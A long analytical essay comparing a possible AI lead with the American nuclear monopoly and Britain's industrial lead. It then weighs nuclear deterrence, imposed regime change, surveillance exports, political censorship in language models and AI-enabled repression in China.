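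The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first American test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count of American weapons. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
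|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

On either count, the arsenal was tiny at first and grew quickly near the end. Much of it also could not be used at short notice. In April 1947 the government probably had the parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. A team of about forty men needed two days to assemble a bomb, and in 1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry one. Soon after Hiroshima, air force planners had asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. By the official count, the arsenal reached the lower number in 1949 and the higher one in 1952.

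Few Americans knew any of this. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. The Soviet government may have had a better idea of the number than Congress did, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, had passed on production figures.

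The United States first tried to negotiate. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic materials and plants, including American ones. The authority would inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union objected to the inspections and wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the talks stalled. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their territory and stop their own bomb project while the United States kept the only existing bombs.

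Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought that if America were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Bertrand Russell mostly argued that the Western powers should give the Soviet Union an ultimatum to join a world government, even at the risk of war. He expected Stalin to give way. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany. Truman never issued such an ultimatum.

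That June the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin, so the bomb evidently frightened Stalin less than Churchill had hoped. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied the city by air for almost a year. Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The atomic monopoly may have contributed to his restraint, but it did not get the Soviet Union out of eastern Germany.

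Spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb, gave Moscow a description of it, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so the monopoly would probably have ended by the early 1950s without it.

### Why the monopoly did not become control

A shortage of bombs is enough to explain American restraint until about 1947. Thirteen bombs could have killed hundreds of thousands of people, but they could not have kept the Red Army out of Western Europe. Even in May 1949, a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or do much to slow its army.

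Poor intelligence made the shortage worse. American planners relied partly on old maps and captured German aerial photographs. They did not know where the main Soviet atomic plants were, so an attack meant to prevent a Soviet bomb might have missed the project.

Americans were also tired of war. Their armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. After a successful attack, the United States would have had to occupy the Soviet Union, the largest country in the world, and few voters wanted to send their sons to do it.

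Moral restraint is harder to measure. In July 1948 Truman told advisers that the atomic bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and he refused to hand it over to the armed forces. But American war plans still relied on it, so his reluctance was far from a promise never to use it.

Officials also thought they had more time, and a government that expects to stay ahead for years has little reason to risk a war now. Groves had spoken of fifteen or twenty years. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and repeated that estimate three weeks after the Soviet test.

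The early 1950s provide a rough test of these explanations. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union, whose bombers could barely reach American cities. Nobody still believed in a long American monopoly. Yet both Truman and Eisenhower rejected preventive war, so a shortage of bombs and misplaced confidence cannot be the whole explanation. Other reasons not to attack remained, including the likely harm to Western Europe, the problem of governing a defeated Soviet Union and revulsion at a surprise attack. The test is rough because by then the Soviet Union could have used its own bombs against America's allies.

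Better weapons did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union either. Norris (2013) finds in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance and that the United States could never exploit its superiority. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device less than ten months after the United States did, although the Soviet device was simpler and much weaker.

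### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead lasted far longer. The economic historian Angus Maddison put Britain's share of world output at about 3 percent in 1700, 5 percent in 1820 and 9 percent in 1870. Its lead in heavy industry was much larger. Around 1860 Britain had about 2 percent of the world's people but produced roughly half of the world's iron and coal. By the mid-1890s the United States and Germany both made more steel than Britain.

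In his paper for Forethought, Davidson says that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. Maddison's figures show an eightfold rise only if the period starts around 1500, long before the steam engine. Britain's share roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about half of world output, only just reaching the threshold Davidson thinks a country must cross to outgrow the rest.

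Britain tried to protect its industrial lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843, but people left anyway. Samuel Slater memorised the design of a cotton-spinning machine and took it to the United States in 1789. Ten years later William Cockerill was building textile machines in what is now Belgium.

By the early twentieth century Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's land, and industry had made some of the conquests much easier. Steam gunboats helped a small British force defeat China in the first Opium War of 1839 to 1842. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns killed more than 10,000 people and lost about 50. But the East India Company had taken control of Bengal by 1765, before factories gave Britain much of an advantage, and most of its soldiers were Indians. Britain often ruled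 through local soldiers and allied princes, which worked best where no strong state could organise resistance.

Nothing similar happened in Europe. Ding thinks a large supply of mechanics made Britain rich, but it did not give Britain enough soldiers to rule its neighbours. France, Prussia and Russia had bigger armies, could copy British machines within a generation and could unite against any country that tried to dominate the continent. Britain needed Austrian, Prussian and Russian armies to defeat Napoleon. In the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 it needed French help to take one Russian naval base, and the tsars kept their throne. It stood aside in 1870 and 1871 while Prussia defeated France and united Germany, which later became Britain's most dangerous rival.

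The European powers were well behind Britain in industry for decades, but they could defend themselves while they caught up.

### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

China can defend itself partly because it has nuclear weapons, about 600 in 2025 by outside estimates. A lead in AI would bring full dominance over China or Russia only if the leader could escape retaliation.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make dominance over rivals possible. The leader might find and destroy all of a rival's submarines and mobile missiles at once, or build a nearly perfect missile defence. RAND (2018) raised a similar worry before today's AI boom, warning after workshops with AI and nuclear specialists that the nuclear balance depends on conditions that may not hold. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats it as possible that superintelligence would provide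 a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems and overwhelm its forces.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disagrees in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He points out that a state trying to disarm a rival would have to find every weapon the rival could use to retaliate, and that a huge amount of equipment would have to work the first time, since nobody can rehearse such an attack on a real opponent.

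If a hypothetical attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of a rival's 200 weapons, and the outcomes are independent, it will destroy all 200 only about 13 percent of the time. To destroy them all nine times in ten, it would need about a 99.95 percent chance per weapon. Better AI might improve these odds, but Fearon doubts that any AI could estimate them reliably.

The rival would also respond. It could hide and disperse its forces, add decoys, further isolate its command systems from outside networks, and develop delivery systems that a missile shield does not cover. Russia has already done some of this in response to American missile defences. Fearon thinks a state could take many of these measures without AGI, although he accepts that they would be expensive and could create new dangers.

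Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence partly because nobody can say what it would be able to do, when a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's chapter does contain an answer, which is that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to build it would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with so much power.

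Fearon's case is strongest when the lead is short and the follower can see what is coming. New submarines take years to build, so in a fast intelligence explosion the follower would have to rely largely on the forces it already had. The chances in the example might also not be independent, since one flaw in a command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon himself says that AI could greatly help a state's conventional forces, at least for a while, if it crippled the enemy's military networks and protected the state's own, but he does not know whether this is realistic.

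Even so, the leading state would be risking its own cities on an untested plan. A president might much prefer another twenty years of rivalry to a plan with a 90 percent chance of success.

### What a poorer nuclear state can keep

A country with nuclear weapons can devastate an attacker without first defeating its army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 percent as many people as the United States. Invading it would be extremely dangerous, even though the United States has thousands more warheads.

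Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The Kim family cares more about staying in power than Americans care about removing it, so it can outbid them.

The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's. If that gap does not let Washington choose North Korea's government, a similar gap created by AI might not let it choose China's. North Korea is an imperfect example, though. It survived for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, but it had China's support and artillery in range of Seoul.

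Nuclear weapons also protect less than a country might want. A threat of nuclear war is easier to believe when a government's survival is at stake than when it is defending a distant partner or marginal territory. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has lost power or China is no longer a great power. Nuclear weapons are a good defence against a foreign army trying to remove the Party, but they would do much less to stop China from losing its customers, partners and influence.

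Nuclear weapons also cannot prevent a collapse at home. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of them when it fell apart in 1991. The leading state might use AI propaganda to encourage a similar collapse in a rival, but Fearon expects such propaganda to spread distrust and division rather than make people believe whatever its author wants. That could badly weaken the rival without giving the leading state control of it.

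### Routes without war

A leading country might gain through wealth some of the influence it could not gain by force. Fearon's argument suggests that even a country that had outgrown all the others, as Davidson imagines, would not control a nuclear power. But a country that made most of the world's goods could still decide who received its investment and its best technology, and most governments would find it hard to refuse its terms. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, examines the resources behind national power, deterrence, and a state's ability to understand its situation.

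Alliances are a second route to dominance. After 1945 the United States led Western Europe and Japan largely by offering protection, loans and access to its market. It helped found NATO in April 1949, while it was still the only nuclear power. This is probably the best precedent for Amodei's entente, since the alliance outlived the Soviet Union. But that took four decades, and the allies remained free to disobey, as France did when it left NATO's military command in 1966.

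A world government would go much further. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that its author describes as closer to work in progress, explains how one might emerge without anyone planning it. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If an intelligence explosion soon produced superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm other powers without bloodshed and block their AI projects. Nobody could then force the board to share its power, though it might choose to.

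Whether anyone could stop this in time depends on who runs the project. A government can watch a private company and take it over. Other countries could restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding components that chip factories need. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to stop. Forethought still thinks the prospect of world government is a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies, because the others could resist a member that turned authoritarian.

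The coalition's members would have to renegotiate its rules after a set number of years. Countries would have fixed, weighted votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. The United States held about 61 percent of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964 and accepted a smaller share in the permanent agreement of 1971. The United States would find control of superintelligence much harder to give up than votes in Intelsat.

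Forethought has several reasons for leaving most countries out. The United States would probably refuse to share control with all of them. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to representing a hundred million people matters far more than extending representation from there to eight billion, though this argument is unlikely to satisfy the 1.4 billion people in China.

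Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and "credible reassurances" about their sovereignty. China would want a reason to believe those reassurances, and its own nuclear weapons are the obvious one, because a country that can retaliate does not have to rely on trust. But if the coalition let other countries keep that ability, it would not be a world government in Bostrom's sense. If it insisted on disarming them first, it would be asking the weaker side to give up its protection while the stronger side kept its own, a demand that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

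### Where the analogies fail for AI

Early in the nuclear age, American planners had no good answer to what would follow a Soviet defeat. If machines could run and police an occupied country, war-weary voters would constrain leaders less. Moral restraint might also weaken if leaders believed they could disarm a rival without killing anyone. And an AI force could grow faster than the early nuclear arsenal did, because anyone with spare chips can quickly copy a trained model, though drones and robots would still have to be manufactured.

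The speed of the Soviet recovery is also less reassuring for AI. Once the Soviet Union could destroy a few American cities, the larger American arsenal mattered much less. AI may have no comparable point at which a follower has enough capability to offset the leader's advantage. A country defending its networks with last year's best model could be nearly helpless against attacks using the best model released this year.

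In other ways the United States had an easier task in the 1940s than an AI leader would have now. The Soviet Union could not strike American territory then, whereas Russia and China can now. After Hiroshima, everyone also knew who had the bomb, while governments and researchers still argue about how to measure a lead in AI.

A follower in AI might have much less time to catch up than the decades Britain's European rivals had. Robot armies would also make a shortage of soldiers, which helped keep Britain from controlling the continent, less of an obstacle. But China's nuclear missiles could destroy Los Angeles within hours, whereas the Prussian army of 1870 had no way to do that to London.

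Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor advanced AI of their own. A leader that could not safely threaten China or Russia might still be able to dominate many of these countries. Britain's empire may therefore be a better guide to the risks of an AI lead than Britain's relations with Prussia or Russia.

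## Whether dominant powers spread their political systems

Step 4 of the lock-in argument requires a state that dominates its rivals to also spread its political system or protect it abroad. Powerful states have often tried to do this, but many of the systems they set up later collapsed, and others changed in ways their sponsors had not intended.

### Waves of regime change

In *Aftershocks*, Seva Gunitsky (2017) argues that democracy, fascism and communism spread in bursts during the twentieth century, and that each burst followed the sudden rise or fall of a great power. He describes three ways such a shift changes governments elsewhere: coercion, inducement and emulation.

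Coercion becomes easier after a big war because the winner's army is already abroad and people are more willing than usual to accept an occupation. The Soviet Union installed communist governments in Eastern Europe this way after 1945. Inducement works through trade, aid and patronage, as when American aid under the Marshall Plan encouraged Western European countries to choose democracy over communism. Emulation may require nothing from the great power. A war or an economic crisis shows which systems cope under pressure, and people elsewhere copy the winner's system or abandon the loser's.

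Political systems have spread through varying mixtures of coercion and imitation. After 1918 the new states of central and eastern Europe adopted parliaments and wide suffrage mainly by imitation, since the United States did little to promote democracy there. In the 1930s, although Germany never became stronger than the United States, fascism attracted imitators because Germany seemed to be recovering from the Depression while the United States was not. A country that grew visibly rich from AI might also attract imitators long before it could coerce other countries.

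In a related article, *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), Gunitsky tests the argument statistically. He finds that changes in great powers' relative strength help explain the waves even after accounting for domestic conditions and the influence of neighbouring countries. But the century had only four such shifts, a small number for a general theory. The usual measures of national power, such as output, steel production and the size of armies, would also not show a lead in AI until the leader had turned it into wealth or weapons.

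The most recent shift fits the theory least well. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Kyle Lascurettes points out that the index Gunitsky uses still put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in the mid-1980s. Most of the Soviet decline on that index came between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in Eastern Europe had started to fall. Their fall may therefore have caused much of the Soviet loss of power. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet domestic reforms set off the shift, but replies that it affected other countries in much the same way as earlier shifts had.

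### How far the waves receded

Every democratic wave in the table later lost ground. The first two rows use counts from Huntington's *Democracy's Third Wave* (1991). The last row uses data from the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, as reported in Levitsky and Way's *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* (2024).

| Shift in power | Where democracy spread | Democracies near the peak | Democracies later |
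|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | New states in central and eastern Europe | 29 (1926) | 12 (1942) |
| 1945 | Western Europe, Japan, briefly South America | 36 (1962) | 30 (1975) |
| 1989–91 | Eastern Europe, parts of Africa | 96 (2017) | 90 (2022) |

The counts only roughly measure the effect of each shift. They include older democracies and countries that changed for other reasons, such as Spain after Franco, and the fall to 12 includes democracies that Germany conquered. Gunitsky slightly overstates the failure after the First World War by calling it total, since Finland remained a democracy.

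Gunitsky blames the reversals largely on what he calls democratic overstretch. For a few years, foreign pressure and excitement push countries into democracy whether or not they have a strong middle class, a stable economy or any experience of elections. According to *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (Gunitsky, 2014), the groups that united against the old regime then quarrel over how to govern, and reformers who copied a neighbour's revolution discover that their own country is different. Dictators learn as well. After Zambia's president lost an election in 1991, other African leaders began advising one another on how to hold elections without losing them.

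Outside powers also lose interest. In the early 1990s, Western governments made aid to Africa conditional on reform, but within a few years they had turned to other priorities. A leading AI power might have more money and better tools for promoting its system, but its governments would still need to care about the task for decades.

How far democracy has declined since the Cold War depends on whether one counts countries or people. WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026) reports 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, and says that democracy for the average person has fallen back to its 1978 level. Levitsky and Way object to such averages, which give populous countries more weight, because the results depend heavily on how researchers rate India. V-Dem's own data showed only 44 democracies in 1986, so most of the gain in the number of democracies has survived.

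Levitsky and Way credit democracy's survival partly to economic growth. The number of high-income countries that do not depend on oil rose from 25 in 1987 to 53. They also credit the weakness of many would-be dictators, whose police and parties often desert them. Ukraine's security forces, for example, abandoned President Viktor Yanukovych in 2014. Loyal machines could make would-be dictators less vulnerable to such desertions.

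### Systems imposed by force

Strong states tend to impose systems like their own. Owen (2002), in *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions*, identified 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which one state used force to promote particular institutions in another. Democracies, monarchies and communist states all did this, usually in countries that were already unstable. Because Owen collected only cases in which a state used force, his data cannot show how often strong states left their weaker neighbours alone. The cases fall into three historical clusters, so dominant powers have gone through long periods of intervening this way much less.

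In *Forced to Be Free?*, Downes and Monten studied 70 twentieth-century cases in which a foreign government removed a country's leader, to see whether imposed regime change leads to democracy. On average, these countries became little more democratic than similar countries without such an intervention, and interventions by democracies did no better than those by autocracies.

In *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a short version of their study, Downes and Monten explain that replacing only a country's leader almost never leads to democracy. The United States helped bring the Shah to full power in Iran in 1953 and General Pinochet to power in Chile in 1973, and both ruled as dictators. Intervention is more likely to succeed if the foreign power also builds institutions, for example by organising elections, but usually only in countries that are already fairly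 rich, have few ethnic divisions and have some experience of democracy.

Poor, weak states are the easiest for a powerful democracy to overthrow, but they are also the least likely to become democratic afterwards. About 4,500 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the Iraq war, yet ten years after the invasion the country was barely more democratic than before. Using robots might have prevented the American deaths, but it would not have made Sunni and Shia politicians trust each other.

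Peceny (2014) thinks in *Article Review 26* that Downes and Monten's definition may make them too pessimistic. The definition excludes foreign missions that helped end civil wars, such as the one in Bosnia, and American pressure on friendly dictators, as in El Salvador in the 1980s. Some of those countries became more democratic. Building institutions was clearly associated with democracy in the full data, but the link became much less certain when Downes and Monten compared each country with others like it. This comparison is fairer because a foreign power may choose to build institutions where it already expects success.

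### Eastern Europe, Germany and Japan

After 1945, American occupiers rewrote the rules of politics in Japan and, with Britain and France, in western Germany. Both countries already had industrial economies, fairly homogeneous populations and some experience of parliaments. Japan's constitution, drafted largely by Americans, went unamended for more than 75 years.

American troops stayed in both countries for decades, but they did not have to stop crowds from overthrowing either government. Voters could also change policy. After the 1969 election, West Germany's Social Democrats took over leadership of the government and sought better relations with the communist East, despite doubts in Washington. So the system lasted partly because it let West Germans disagree with the United States, which had helped create it.

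The governments the Soviet Union installed depended much more on military force. Soviet troops put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and a revolution in Hungary in 1956, and they led the invasion that ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev abandoned the policy of using force to keep communist parties in power, and most of these governments fell within months of one another in 1989.

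Czechoslovakia had been an industrial democracy before the war, so by Downes and Monten's standards it was well suited to democracy and poorly suited to dictatorship. Soviet power still kept it communist for four decades. An imposed democracy needs enough local people to want it, or at least to accept its rules, while an imposed dictatorship can survive without that support if someone keeps supplying the force. AI would probably help imposed dictatorships more, because it could supply force more easily than it could create consent.

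North Korea is a partial exception to the Soviet pattern, and it shows that a leading state can lose control of a system it exports even where the system survives. Soviet occupiers put Kim Il Sung in charge, and his family still rules long after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the Kims turned a copy of Soviet communism into a hereditary regime with its own nationalist doctrine, and they played Moscow and Beijing against each other.

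### Surveillance exports

A state can also spread methods of rule by selling equipment. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman collected data on 1,636 deals in which companies sold AI abroad to buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies made 201 of the facial recognition deals, more than companies from any other country, and American companies made 128.

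The economists also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. These countries showed no similar preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technologies. The comparison with other Chinese technologies is the most useful part of the design, because it makes it less likely that Chinese companies simply sell more of everything to autocracies.

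Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition in years of domestic unrest, and their political institutions tended to get worse around the same time. This does not show that the technology caused the decline, because a government frightened by protests might buy it and, in the same year, arrest opponents it would have arrested anyway.

American companies are also a large part of this market. In 2019 the political scientist Steven Feldstein surveyed AI surveillance for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and found Chinese technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32. About half of the world's advanced democracies used AI surveillance. In 2025 the Associated Press found that American companies had largely designed and built China's own surveillance system. How a customer uses the technology therefore depends more on the customer's laws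 and courts than on the seller's form of government.

Surveillance exports are better evidence that China could protect friendly autocracies than that it could create new ones. A president who buys cameras from Huawei does not gain a disciplined ruling party like China's, with tens of millions of members. Beijing can also sell the equipment without any plan to change how the buyer is governed, so the sales are compatible with the limited aims Weiss attributes to China. Even without such a plan, the exports could make the world more autocratic if they keep rulers in power who would otherwise have fallen.

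### Politics inside the models

AI models also carry political content, and people around the world now ask them questions they once took to newspapers or teachers. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 percent.

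False answers are harder for users to notice than refusals, which at least show that something is missing. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI is part of the American government and chose which narratives to test, so this figure deserves more caution than Pan and Xu's.

American models also have a political slant, although this is a different kind of problem from state censorship. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The study measures what Americans perceive, and an answer that looks left-wing in Texas may look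 conservative in Sweden. The US government also uses its purchasing to influence what models say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's idea of political neutrality.

A politically biased chatbot can change people's opinions, at least briefly. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Americans discuss political questions with chatbots, some of which the researchers had made liberal or conservative. People moved towards the biased chatbot's position even when it conflicted with their own party's. But many of the topics were obscure, and changing someone's view of a little-known policy is much easier than persuading them to give up elections. The experiment also did not test whether the effect lasted.

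The Chinese censorship that researchers have measured also mostly concerns China. It may give a Brazilian student a false picture of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre without changing what she thinks of Brazil's constitution. This would help the Chinese Communist Party protect its reputation, which might encourage other countries to copy China's political system, but it falls far short of exporting one-party rule.

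Users of open-weight models can also remove some of the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered questions the original avoided, and said the model's reasoning ability was almost unchanged. A government could also use retraining to add its own censorship. People who can use a model only through a foreign company's website cannot retrain it, and the company could change the model's slant overnight, perhaps without anybody outside the company knowing.

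### Dependence on foreign AI

The most serious of these routes may be dependence on foreign AI, even if the AI carries no political content. In 2025 Oxford researchers found that only about 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran most of the world's capacity. If hospitals, banks and armies in the remaining countries come to rely on foreign AI, the supplier's government could threaten to cut it off. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes this kind of pressure. A state that controls a hub everyone else needs, such as the international system for bank messages, can watch what passes through it or shut others out.

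In March 2025, the United States put pressure on Ukraine by suspending military aid, intelligence sharing, and access to commercial satellite images that Washington had paid for. Within about a week, Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed its help. Ukraine changed its policy on an urgent question, but its political system stayed the same.

How much a country would concede depends on what it could use instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best foreign AI is worth 100 a year to a country and a free open-weight model is worth 80. The country should give up no more than 20 a year for access to the best one. If the best free model were worth only 30, the supplier could demand up to 70. A second supplier of equally good AI would reduce what either could demand, because the two would have to compete on terms.

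Many countries now seem closer to the first case, since open models trail the best closed ones by months. They still need chips to run a model, but buying chips once gives the seller less power than renting access to AI every day. Some countries can also withhold something in return, as the Netherlands can with ASML's chipmaking machines. Small, poor countries usually have nothing comparable, and they would benefit most from having several suppliers.

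These protections would weaken if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, or if an intelligence explosion made a six-month-old model far less valuable than the newest one. If AI did most of a country's work, the supplier could demand much more than a ceasefire or a trade concession, including a change of government. The supplier would still face Downes and Monten's problem afterwards, because forcing a president out would not create the local support that an elected successor would need.

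### What a dominant AI power would want

The historical record supports the claim that a sudden AI lead would change governments elsewhere. It gives weaker support to the claim that countries around the world would lastingly adopt the leader's system, partly because dominant states do not always want them to. In his reply to reviewers, Gunitsky suggests that a rising power promotes its system most actively when it is free to act and feels threatened. Both were true of the United States after 1945. After 1991 it was even freer to act but had much less to fear, so it did less to rebuild other countries' institutions until the attacks of September 2001.

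By Gunitsky's reasoning, a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not bother to change the political systems of countries that posed no danger. If it worried that one of them could secretly build a rival AI, it would have a reason to control laboratories and data centres everywhere, but not necessarily to care whether that country's leaders were elected.

Emulation might also be weaker than in the past. David Edelstein, another of the book's reviewers, points out that nuclear weapons make power more likely to shift gradually, without a war that produces an obvious winner. If both the United States and China grew rich from AI, neither system would look like a failure, and other governments could copy the technology without copying either political system.

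AI could let a state use the Soviet method with far fewer soldiers, because autonomous weapons could do the work of the several hundred thousand troops Moscow needed in East Germany alone. But those troops were still stationed there in 1989, and the East German government fell because Gorbachev chose not to use them. A leader with obedient autonomous weapons could make the same choice.

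## Whether AI helps autocracies survive more than democracies

If AI makes autocracies harder to overthrow, the world could become more authoritarian even without a dominant state. Rulers who would otherwise have fallen to protests would stay in power, and countries that lost their democracy would be less likely to regain it. The best evidence comes from Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition before today's language models existed.

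### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), by the same four economists who studied surveillance exports, examines the technology's effects inside China. It combines data on nearly three million Chinese government contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. In 28,023 of the contracts, police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

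When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

This shows that local officials believe in the technology, but not that it works. Comparing places that have it with places that don't would be misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can make a protest more or less likely and which no police department chooses. They took 18 weather measures, along with whether other places had unrest on the same day, and predicted how much unrest each prefecture would have. Then they checked whether weather that favours unrest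 led to less of it where police already owned more facial recognition. It did:

Effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

A is how many standard deviations a prefecture's stock of police facial recognition is above the average. One extra standard deviation reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. Where police had bought both facial recognition and many cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

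Unlike the weather, the amount of facial recognition a place bought was not random, so places that bought a lot of it may have differed in other ways, such as having better governments. The economists tested this by looking at facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. Past unrest did not explain the result either. These checks help, but the main estimate is imprecise and is compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

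The study also measures something much milder than a threat to the Communist Party. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands or threats. Fewer such events would make life easier for local officials, but that would not show that AI keeps the Party in power. The economists say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

### Censorship, courts and language models

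Language models let the state automatically monitor what people write. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examined procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements and found that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies, which makes it cheaper for them to obey the rules.

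The government is also pushing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences. It is paying for models in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which companies have little reason to develop. It says openly that these models are meant to monitor and control communication in those languages.

Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements and found that companies still hire human censors for the cultural and political judgment that software lacks, though they expect this need to shrink. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, paid for the study. The study's documents show well what the Chinese state is buying, but they are weak evidence of whether the purchases make the Party safer. Nobody seems to have run a test like the one in *AI-tocracy* on language models.

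How much censorship helps a ruler depends on what it hides. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that information threatens an autocracy mainly by showing people what others know and are likely to do, which makes collective action possible, and that criticism of the government matters less. A chatbot that let millions of people complain in private might therefore do the Party little harm, but it could be dangerous if it also told them how many others were complaining.

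*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes three methods of censorship identified by the political scientist Margaret Roberts. Governments can frighten people, make information slow or awkward to find, or bury it under other material. Fear can backfire because obvious censorship draws attention to what it hides. AI makes the other two methods easier, since a chatbot can change the subject or produce large amounts of harmless text.

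### The dictator's dilemma

The more a ruler frightens people through repression, the less he can find out what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the "dictator's dilemma." Citizens hide their opinions, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, and officials report what the ruler wants to hear.

An example similar to one of Kuran's shows why this can be fatal. Imagine ten people who all secretly dislike the government. One will protest alone. Two will join once two others are protesting, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. Only the first person protests, and the government looks secure. But if one of the two people who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, he joins, which brings in the next person, and soon all ten are in the street. Nine of them have not changed their minds, so neither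 the ruler nor the protesters could easily have predicted the uprising.

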